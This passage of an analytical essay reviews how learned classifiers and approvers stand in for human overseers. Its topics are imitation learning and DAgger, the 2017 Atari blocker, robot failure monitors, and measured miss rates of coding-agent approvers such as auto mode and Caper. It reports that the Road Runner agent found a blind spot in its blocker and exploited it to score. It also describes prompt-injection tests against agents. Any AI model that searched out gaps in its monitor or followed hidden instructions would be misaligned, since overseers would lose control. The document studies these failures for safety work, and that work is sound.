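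The clones also often failed when the task changed, and the method couldn't guarantee a good clone from a given set of recordings. Bain and Sammut explain that a clone has learned which action goes with which situation but not what the action is for. If a gust of wind pushes the plane somewhere the pilots never went, the clone has no goal to help it work out what to do. Wind can also cause trouble for other automatic controllers, such as a conventional crane controller from 1982 mentioned in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*.

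Later methods tried to put the goals back in. Stirling asked experts to rate how strongly each control affects each goal, from 0 to 1, and had a program work out plans for many situations, including some in which controls had failed. Suc and Bratko (1999) learned the path a crane operator was trying to follow and, separately, how the crane responds, so that the controller could calculate how to return to the path. This produced working controllers more often than copying the operator's actions did, and their *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning* reports that it was usually better. The kiln rules had a similar advantage because they covered bad conditions, which a recording of a good operator might hardly ever contain.

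### How small mistakes add up

A clone can pass a test on recordings of its teacher and still crash. Let ε be the probability that it makes a mistake in a situation that the teacher would have reached, and T the number of steps in the task. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the clone somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T steps, and one at the last step costs 1. Since the chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most ε, the expected number of bad steps is at most

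ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 50.5. The exact figure is about 37, because the clone can make its first mistake only once. If it could recover immediately from each mistake, it would get only one step wrong on average (100 × 0.01). For a task twice as long, the worst case rises from 37 bad steps to about 114, while the figure with immediate recovery only doubles, to 2.

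The computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that if a clone errs at rate ε in the situations its teacher encounters, its extra cost over T steps can grow like T²ε. This is an upper bound, and in many systems errors add up more slowly. For example, a production rule that takes current stock into account will order less after ordering too much. But a test on the teacher's recordings measures only ε, so it can't show how much errors will compound in a given system.

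In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The clone first learns from recordings of the teacher. It then takes control, at least some of the time, while the computer records the situations it gets into. The teacher gives the right action for each one, and the clone trains again on all the old and new examples. After enough rounds, the examples show it how to recover from its typical mistakes.

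This reduces the extra cost to about uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake adds to the cost if the teacher takes over afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches. With u = 1, the extra cost in the 100-step example is about 1. If the teacher needs five steps to correct a mistake, the extra cost is about 5. If a mistake destroys the plane, u is as large as the number of steps left in the task, and DAgger helps little. In a racing game, Ross and colleagues found that recording more human laps didn't stop their clone from falling off the track, because the laps were so similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the clone stopped falling off.

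DAgger is harder to use on a real plant because someone has to let a poor controller run the plant into trouble. It also requires operators to name the right action while they aren't in control. Bratko's crane operators had trouble describing their skill even without that complication.

### Copying someone who judges

Errors are less likely to compound when a model copies a person who only judges actions. Suppose a learned overseer checks 100 commands from a coding agent and has a 1% chance of misjudging each one. If its decisions don't affect which commands come next, it makes one mistake on average, and an early mistake doesn't make a later one more likely. New labels are also easier to get, since the person was already approving or refusing commands, and people can judge recorded commands without running them. Developers of reward models also collect new human labels as the system they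 are training changes.

In practice, an overseer's decisions affect which commands it sees next. If it blocks a command, the agent may try a different one, and if it wrongly approves one, later commands may come from a session that has already gone wrong. The agent can then lead the overseer into unfamiliar cases even though the overseer never acts itself. The T² argument also counts every bad step equally, so it doesn't measure how much harm a mistake does.

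### What is left for the operator

The first fuzzy controllers in cement making used rules copied from human operators, and cement makers have since tried more ambitious systems. In 2001, the German company Powitec combined machine learning with a model that predicted how the kiln would behave, and its controller ran a kiln for more than 24 hours without manual intervention. ABB, F. L. Smidth and others soon sold similar systems. But by 2020, according to World Cement's *high level control in cement production*, many companies had gone back to fuzzy control because it was more robust. They kept the predictive models for estimating things that are hard to measure.

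This division of labor leaves people with start-ups, breakdowns and the decision to switch the controller off. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that it prepares them poorly for these tasks. Skills get worse without practice, so an operator who has mostly watched a screen will be less able to take over than one who runs the plant every day. But operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. They also monitor poorly, because people can't pay close attention for long to something that rarely changes.

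Starting the kiln by hand at least gave the operators regular practice, and they lost some of it when the controller began handling start-ups too. Christiano's view that a few reviews a day would keep an overseer in practice may hold for judging recorded cases at leisure, but it is less convincing for someone who has to take over a failing kiln.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned the job by running plants manually, and that later generations wouldn't have that experience. The models have the same problem, since correcting a clone with DAgger requires a teacher who still knows the right action. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, if that seemed laughable, having them practice on a simulator. But a simulator can't prepare them for faults nobody has thought of.

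## Can a classifier take over the power to block an agent during training?

Unlike the kiln controllers, which had their rules before anyone connected them to a kiln, a reinforcement learning agent starts with almost nothing. It tries actions and adjusts to the rewards and penalties that follow. Its mistakes are harmless in a video game but can do harm on a road. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues built their blocker to prevent the worst mistakes. They used Atari games and tiny neural networks, so their results are a poor guide to what today's models can recognize. But this was the clearest early test of replacing a human overseer with a learned model, and later researchers kept running into the same problems.

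### Four and a half hours of watching

The researchers counted an action as catastrophic if the overseer would never accept it, even from a beginner. For example, an overseer might let a car that is learning to drive go too slowly, but would never let it hit a pedestrian. Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot the barriers that shelter it. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, the bird must not die on the first level.

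Two of the researchers acted as overseers. They slowed the game down, which isn't possible when driving on a real road, and watched every frame for about four and a half hours. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, they blocked it, and the agent received a penalty. In Pong the paddle moved up instead, in Space Invaders the agent made its move without firing, and in Road Runner it had to choose again. The overseers didn't need to be good at the games, because a correction at the last moment was always enough.

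The classifier, trained on the human overseers' decisions, scores each proposed action and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. The researchers chose a threshold meant to keep the classifier from missing any action it should block. One way to find such a threshold is to start very low, which causes many false alarms, and raise it until the agent can learn the game. After the threshold was set, the overseers permanently stopped supervising, and the classifier supervised the agent at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

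Without blocking, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the classifier did the blocking, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the classifier didn't prevent every death, but it cut the rate from about 5,000 to about 100 per million frames.

The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one first trained to seek out the forbidden zone. This is encouraging, although the rule "keep away from the bottom of the screen" is very simple.

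The classifier could replace the human, but it had to keep blocking actions for as long as the agent was learning, because penalties alone didn't prevent every catastrophe. After the human phase ended, a comparison agent still got large penalties for catastrophes, but nothing blocked its actions. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised agent, but it never stopped causing them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone gets no new examples of what happens there, and further training can make it forget what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers turned off both the learning and the randomness in the agent's choices.

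### How the agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right time, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. Training therefore rewarded the agent for any death that the blocker failed to prevent.

The first Road Runner blocker worked well for 16 million frames. Then the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The blocker still stopped the usual way of dying, but the agent had found another, in a part of the screen that looked unlike the blocker's training examples. The agent didn't need any information about the blocker to find it. It tried actions at random, and training reinforced whatever got past the blocker and scored points, so training was in effect a long search for the blocker's mistakes.

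The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used for training, then retrained the classifier. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The mistakes in the labels aren't surprising, since labeling 20,000 frames in four and a half hours means labeling one every 0.8 seconds. In Goldberg's study of clinicians, the regression averaged out such mistakes. A blocker that must never miss can't rely on averaging, because a few wrong labels in one part of the game may leave a gap there, and an agent that plays for millions of frames has plenty of time to find it. Because the game counts deaths, the researchers could tell that the blocker was failing without having to watch it, an advantage that many overseers lack.

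### The safer the agent, the dearer the data

Saunders and colleagues worked out how much human time their method needs:

C = t × ρ × N

- C is the total time a person spends watching.
- t is the time it takes to judge one observation.
- ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one.
- N is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs.

The formula follows from the fact that the person has to look at everything. If one observation in ρ is catastrophic, collecting N catastrophic examples means judging ρ × N observations at t seconds each. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so

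C = 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The value of ρ was this low only because a new agent blunders constantly. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

C = 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days.

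That is 110 days of round-the-clock work, or well over a year of 40-hour weeks, to teach a classifier one very simple rule. Outside a game, anyone would want to start with a careful agent, but a careful agent makes very few mistakes for the classifier to learn from. Making agents learn faster can even increase the human time needed, because they stop making the mistakes sooner. Coding agents present the same problem, since most of their commands are harmless.

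Some catastrophes also happen only late in training. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges they could fall from. At 0.8 seconds a frame, a human overseer would have to watch for two and a half years without a break.

Blocking can also make examples harder to find. In Space Invaders, once the overseer had stopped the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples for all three barriers would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the center or on the right.

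### Cutting the human time

In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) kept ρ low by hiding the penalties for catastrophes from the agent while they collected labels, so that it wouldn't learn to avoid obstacles, and by sometimes starting it right next to an obstacle. Labeling took three to five hours per task, at about a tenth of a second per label. The extra attempts at catastrophe are fine in a simulator, but on a real machine the overseer would have to catch every one.

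Another approach is to use an agent that needs less experience. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, had theirs learn to predict the results of its actions and plan with those predictions before switching to ordinary reinforcement learning. A person blocked dangerous actions for at most 1,000 steps, and a classifier then took over. They counted catastrophes during training in two simple grid games:

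| | 4×4 grid | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary agent with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planning agent | 49 | 100 |
| Planning agent with blocker | 7 | 22 |

The planning agent did better with or without a blocker, so only part of the improvement came from better oversight. The bottom row still shows 22 catastrophes, although a blocker trained on 1,000 steps of the planning agent's data had caught every dangerous action in a test on held-out examples from Island Navigation. Perhaps the agent later reached situations unlike those in the test.

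Many dangers also can't be avoided at the last moment. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested agents on game layouts they had never seen. In small grids, where a mistake put the agent in lava one step later, a blocking classifier reduced the number of catastrophes. But with more than 100 training layouts, it also made the agent finish fewer games, possibly because it was too cautious. In CoinRun, a jumping game, the agent lands in the lava several steps after a bad jump and can't change course in mid-air. There the researchers combined the decisions of several agents instead of using a blocker, but this hardly helped.

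To catch delayed dangers, Xu and colleagues built a system that predicts the next several steps and applies the blocker to the predicted situations. They tested it on a sliding puck that must not enter a forbidden area. A version of the 2017 method worked well when the puck could stop at once, but failed when the puck needed about a dozen steps to brake from full speed. In that harder case, the new system allowed almost no catastrophes. However, someone has to know how many steps ahead it must predict to work.

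In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) moved the dangerous situations out of the real environment. Twenty people each explored a 3D world for eight hours while trying to stay safe, and a neural network learned from their recordings to generate videos of that world. People then drew a curve for each clip to show how well things were going from moment to moment, and a reward model learned from the curves. The system could generate clips that the reward model scored as especially good or bad, so nobody had to wait for rare disasters to occur.

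The resulting agents caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events in training than a standard agent, and most of the remaining ones were mistakes by the people exploring. The method still took a lot of human work, with 10 hours spent judging the clips and 160 spent exploring.

### Robots with learned failure monitors

Robots can break things while they learn. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) deliberately recorded failures and recoveries from near-failures. One model learned to predict whether the robot's next few actions would end in a failure that would need a person to step in, such as pushing a fragile object into a wall. When it predicted one, a second model steered the robot away. Both models stayed fixed while the robot kept learning. In three tasks with a real robot arm, such failures fell by 73.1% on average.

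According to *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), people who supervise robots in training mostly step in because the robot is not making progress, so preventing accidents may not take up most of their time. The paper's model estimates how well the task is going. When progress stalls for a while, it steers the robot toward a situation that led to recovery in the past. Across five tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a memory module, the share of steps that people controlled fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the success rate rose from 81% to 88%. When Deng and colleagues tried Li and colleagues' method on the same tasks, people controlled 24.6% of the steps, and the success rate was 77%.

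Deng and colleagues still need people to handle failures that are rare, unsafe or unlike anything in the model's memory, so these figures don't show that a model can replace a person who guards against disaster. The model took over the routine interventions and left the hard ones to people, much as the kiln controllers did.

A model of human interventions can also decide when to call a person. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, trained such a model after an expert had watched two runs in a driving simulator. With the same 2,000 steps of expert time, their agent completed 82% of test drives, compared with about 60% for agents that asked for help when they were uncertain. However, the expert was another neural network, which doesn't get tired or give careless labels.

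A monitor has to notice a failure and then trigger an intervention that works. In the packing trials that *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes, a learned monitor caught 15 of 18 failures by a real robot, and the robot recovered from 13 of those 15. The monitor never triggered a recovery by mistake. Missing three failures in 18 may be acceptable for packing, but Saunders and colleagues wanted zero misses. *RESCUE* (2026) argues for judging a monitor together with the interventions that its alarms trigger, because predicting failures well isn't enough. A result from Deng and colleagues supports this. When they removed the part of their system that picks a situation to return to, the system was just as good at deciding when to step in, but the success rate on two tasks fell from 95% to 85%.

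The newest systems may not need any recorded interventions. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, watch a simulated robot through its cameras and step in when the robot went for the wrong object or got stuck. Nobody trained the model for these tasks. The robot's success rate rose from 57.5% to 70.5% over 200 scenes. The overseer rescued 37 of the 85 attempts that had failed without it but spoiled 11 of the 115 that had succeeded.

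Shen and colleagues give a formula for this trade-off:

S = b·r + (1 − b)·s

Here S is the success rate with the overseer, b is the success rate without it, r is the share of successes that the overseer preserves, and s is the share of failures that it rescues. In the test, r was 0.904 and s was 0.435. Suppose the same overseer, with the same r and s, watched a better robot that succeeds 90% of the time on its own. The success rate would fall to 0.9 × 0.904 + 0.1 × 0.435, or about 86%. The overseer stops improving the success rate once the robot succeeds about 82% of the time on its own. But this calculation treats all failures as equally bad, and preventing one disaster may be worth spoiling many successes.

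### Small networks and missing labels

Some of the trouble in 2017 came from using small networks trained from scratch. The Pong blocker had two image-processing layers with four filters each, followed by two layers of ten units, and the Road Runner blocker was only a little larger. Neither had already learned to recognize a bird or a coyote, so a death in an unusual part of the screen was unfamiliar. A modern vision model would probably recognize it. Such a model could also learn a rule from far fewer than 120 examples, or from a written description, which would reduce N and the human labor required. But people would still need examples of catastrophes to test the model on.

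Using a larger network as the blocker doesn't stop training from rewarding an agent for getting past it, and reward models have a similar problem. The test by Shen and colleagues doesn't show how well a stronger overseer would work against agents that can adapt to it, because their robots had finished learning.

The other limit is that the person stops overseeing the agent once the classifier takes over. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that must avoid catastrophe at every step and can ask a mentor what to do. It proves that if the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks toward zero, in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

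The proof divides the situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help predict the right action in the next. An agent that rarely asks has no answer for most regions and has to guess. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but the risks add up. Taking a 0.1% risk 5,000 times leaves less than a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Real dangers usually follow more of a pattern than that. Plaut and colleagues also proved that an agent can safely ask less and less often if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, similar situations call for similar actions, and the agent asks whenever a situation is unfamiliar. Even then, the rate of questions may fall slowly. If a single number describes each situation, their limit on the number of questions grows roughly as T^(5/6), where T is the number of steps. A run 100 times as long could then need about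 46 times as many questions, or about 90 times as many if ten numbers describe each situation.

Saunders and colleagues stopped collecting human judgments after a few hours. This was safe in Pong because the rule was simple and the untrained agent broke it constantly while people were watching. In Road Runner, the agent found a new way of dying millions of frames after the human oversight had ended.

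## Do automatic approvers catch what human approvers catch?

The 2017 blocker had to learn only one simple rule per game, and its failures could be counted from the game. A coding agent's permission requests are harder to judge, because a command the user wants in one session can do serious damage in another. In Anthropic's direct comparison, its automatic approver caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But other tests of auto mode, which uses this approver, have found much higher miss rates, mostly because they counted different things. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

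### How the two approvers decide

Auto mode approves actions that only read or search, and actions that the user's own settings narrowly allow, without having a model judge them. It also approves edits to files inside the project folder this way, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

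The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions so far. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations, and also withholds the results of its actions because a file or web page might contain text meant to hijack the agent. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent supplies a job number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it, because it doesn't see those results.

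The classifier applies a written policy by comparing each action with a list of things to block, then with a short list of exceptions (such as installing packages the project already declares), and then with what the user asked for. The block rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't cover deleting a whole batch of them. Users and companies can edit the lists. Anthropic later added a category that the classifier should never approve, which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

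When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. The user gets involved only if the agent asks or if enough blocks bring back manual approval. If the agent is running unattended, the program stops instead.

OpenAI's Auto-review considers only requests to leave the sandbox. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewing agent weighs the user's intent, the environment, a security policy and the action's likely effects, and it can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. It gives a reason when it refuses, and in more than half of those cases Codex then finds an acceptable way to continue. Repeated refusals stop the run.

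Neither company describes its approver as an imitation of users' past approvals. OpenAI did test Auto-review on past approvals, and it accepted 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved in March 2026. So it rarely blocks requests that users approve, though some of those in the sample may have deserved a refusal.

### 1,053 planted commands

To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

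The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person check the commands that auto mode's classifier allowed would have raised the number blocked in this study only from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Perhaps the commands it allowed also looked less dangerous to the testers.

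The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They blocked about 17% of those that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the testers' drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner, and they may have been careless from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

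### Testers are not owners

With over a thousand testers, chance has little effect on these percentages. A bigger concern is that the testers may not have behaved like programmers at work. They were probably less careful because the code wasn't theirs and losing it wouldn't have harmed them, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. They also lacked an owner's knowledge of the project, such as which branches colleagues are using.

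The commands were probably easy for the classifier to judge. They were clearly dangerous, and because they replaced the text of an unrelated prompt, they presumably had little to do with the tester's request. A policy that compares each action with the user's request should do well on such cases. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands it used. If the testers saw the same few repeatedly, the 937 successes could come from a handful of easy decisions.

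The study also gives no false-alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode clearly doesn't block everything, since it blocked only 0.4% of employees' ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

Even so, owners of the code would have to catch more than six times as many of these commands as the testers did to match auto mode. The study is good evidence that people who click through a stream of prompts miss most dangers, including blatant ones, but it is much weaker evidence about an engineer who gets two prompts a day and reads both.

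Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The users were working on their own code, but they had chosen which mode to use, and careful users may have chosen differently from the rest. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety system flagged auto mode sessions more often for trivial reasons, the share with serious harm would be smaller even if there was just as much harm.

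### Approval fatigue

Other evidence suggests the testers weren't unusual. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven kinds of action, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 36% for access to the internet or outside tools and 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files.

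Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely to approve without close review (61%, against 67% of the others). Those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, and something approved without close review isn't necessarily dangerous. Still, these answers give little reason to expect owners to do six times better than the testers.

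Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans in which the agent describes what it intends to do. Users see a plan before the work starts, and it concerns something they have opinions about, whereas a permission prompt may be one line of shell script and the fortieth prompt that afternoon. Many rejected plans were presumably harmless and just not what the user wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger, but it does suggest that they still pay attention when the question is worth asking.

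By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, so its classifier checks commands that previously ran without human review.

### Why the miss rates disagree

Four measurements of auto mode's miss rate range from 11% to 81%:

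| Test | Dangerous actions | Auto mode missed | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands planted in testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11% | 86% |
| Real actions from employees' sessions | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| Ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only | 91 | 70% | Not measured |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81% | Not measured |

The 17% comes from 52 actions that agents actually tried to take while working for Anthropic's employees. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the result is compatible with the 11% from the planted commands.

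In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every change it found did more harm than good. The classifier has little opportunity to make this mistake with a planted command, since nothing the user said sounds like consent to it.

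Employees had refused some of the 52 actions, so the classifier may have let through a few that a person had stopped. Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how auto mode handles uncertain consent, using 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Many had a clear aim but vague limits. For example, a user might ask the agent to deal with "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held similarly named jobs for other tickets and other people. A fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of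 these, 142 affected something off limits, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142.

Many of these actions never reached the classifier. The overall miss rate is

m = u + (1 − u) × c

where u is the share of dangerous actions that nobody reviews and c is the classifier's miss rate on the rest. Of the 142 dangerous actions, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review, so u was 0.36. The classifier missed 64 of the other 91, so c was 0.70, and

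m = 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.81

Even a perfect classifier would have missed 36%. In the study with paid testers, u was zero by design because every planted command appeared in a permission prompt. This difference matters when comparing the classifier with people, because Claude Code's manual mode asks before changing files. A user would have had the chance to refuse these edits, though they might have approved them without reading them.

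Anthropic exempts such edits because version control makes them easy to review and undo. This makes sense for source code, but in the test the project folder also held files that represented the state of a running system, such as a list of jobs. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it edited those files directly. Real projects may not often be set up this way. Also, one of the four tasks, deleting stored files, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task, the miss rate is 64%.

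That is still high, and so is the 70% for actions that the classifier did review. The forbidden items closely resembled the permitted ones, and the classifier doesn't receive the command output that might have shown who owned each job. It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it reviewed, or 32%, so it wasn't simply lenient. When the request concerned a higher-risk system, the classifier caught more of the dangerous actions but blocked many more of the safe ones. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

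Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately looked for borderline cases. Their test also had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have done better. The owner of the jobs would probably recognize a colleague's job in a prompt, but only if they read the prompt.

In OpenAI's snapshot, Auto-review refused seven of the 720 requests it reviewed, or about 1%. Calculating its miss rate would require counting the dangerous requests among the 713 it approved. If all seven refusals were correct, one dangerous approval would mean that it missed one dangerous request in eight, and 63 would mean that it missed nine in ten. Because its ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous cases, OpenAI also made up some in which an agent goes too far while trying to help. Auto-review caught 90.3% of these, close to auto mode's result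 on the planted commands. Testers have also misled both companies' reviewers into approving actions that they should have blocked, and neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee.

An approver can also get credit for stopping attacks that the agent would have resisted on its own. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads could make it do serious harm. None of the attacks worked on Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% worked with permission checks off, so the models resisted nearly all of them without the classifier. Auto-review made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the success rate from 19% with full access to 5.8%. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but he pointed to the 11% that it missed and wanted more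 independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions.

### Running the command first

A permission prompt may not contain the information needed to judge the proposed action. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to remove temporary files and rebuild a program, and the agent might propose the standard command. What that command deletes depends on a file in the project, so it could remove only temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another. The prompt would show a person or a classifier the same harmless-looking line in both cases.

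Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built an approver called Caper that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated environment, turns off outside network access and runs the command. It then gives a language model a short report, including which files changed, whether the command read any passwords, and whether it tried to connect to anything. Caper keeps the results if the model allows the command; otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was blocked.

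The researchers replaced Claude Code's usual classifier with Caper and kept the other parts the same. On 682 tasks in which the obvious way to do the job causes harm, the share that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On 102 tasks in which the damage came from code that the command ran, it fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The agent and the approver both used models from companies other than Anthropic, so these aren't the harm rates of auto mode as Anthropic sells it. But both versions used the same models, which makes the comparison fair.

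Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. Outside Claude Code, the researchers used the twins to find out what kind of information helps an approver:

| Information given to the approver | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
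| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the approver predicted a command's effects, it prevented slightly more harm than when it observed them, but it also blocked most of the harmless twins. Observing the effects let it distinguish harmful cases from their harmless twins, but this depended on having a capable model. With a weaker model, observing the effects cut the share of harmless twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9% but raised the share of tasks that ended in harm from 25.5% to 33.3%.

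Caper can't undo anything that happens outside the isolated environment, so it cuts off the network. A program may also behave differently the next time it runs, and neither set of tasks included an attacker trying to exploit that. Caper reviews only shell commands, so it wouldn't have stopped the file edits in the test by Ji and colleagues. Most of the harms Caper caught happened inside the sandbox, where Codex's reviewer wouldn't have seen them.

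Nobody has yet given the same report to human approvers. They might also do much better if they could read in it that a command had just deleted the source code. In the survey, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, although this doesn't prove that one habit causes the other.

### Approving changes to code

Software companies usually have a second programmer review each change before adding it to the shared code. At Meta, AI tools have increased the number of changes beyond what people can review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some changes without a human reviewer. It had reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to the code.

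RADAR first excludes whole categories, such as code subject to financial reporting rules. A model trained to predict which changes will cause problems in Meta's live services then scores the rest. By default, only the lowest-risk 5% of changes written by engineers qualify, but the limit can be 50% for automated sources with a good record. Next, a language model reads the change and must place every part in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any change that shows a sign of risk goes to a person. Automated sources must also have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days, and their approved changes take effect after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

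RADAR therefore pairs a risk score trained on outcomes with a language model that stands in for the reviewer. Meta can train the risk score because it finds out what happened to the changes it accepted.

RADAR-approved changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and programmers later reversed them at a third of the rate. RADAR picks the safest changes and leaves people the rest, so these rates don't show that it reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score's riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% contain the remaining 40%, so even before review, they cause incidents at about one-thirteenth of the rate of the riskiest 10%.

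Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate RADAR's own effect, since nobody assigned changes to it at random. Experts reviewed all the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, though that is hard to know afterward. A proper test would randomly send some low-risk changes to human reviewers and compare the results. Wrongly approving a change also does less harm than wrongly approving a dangerous command, because Meta releases changes in stages and can reverse them.

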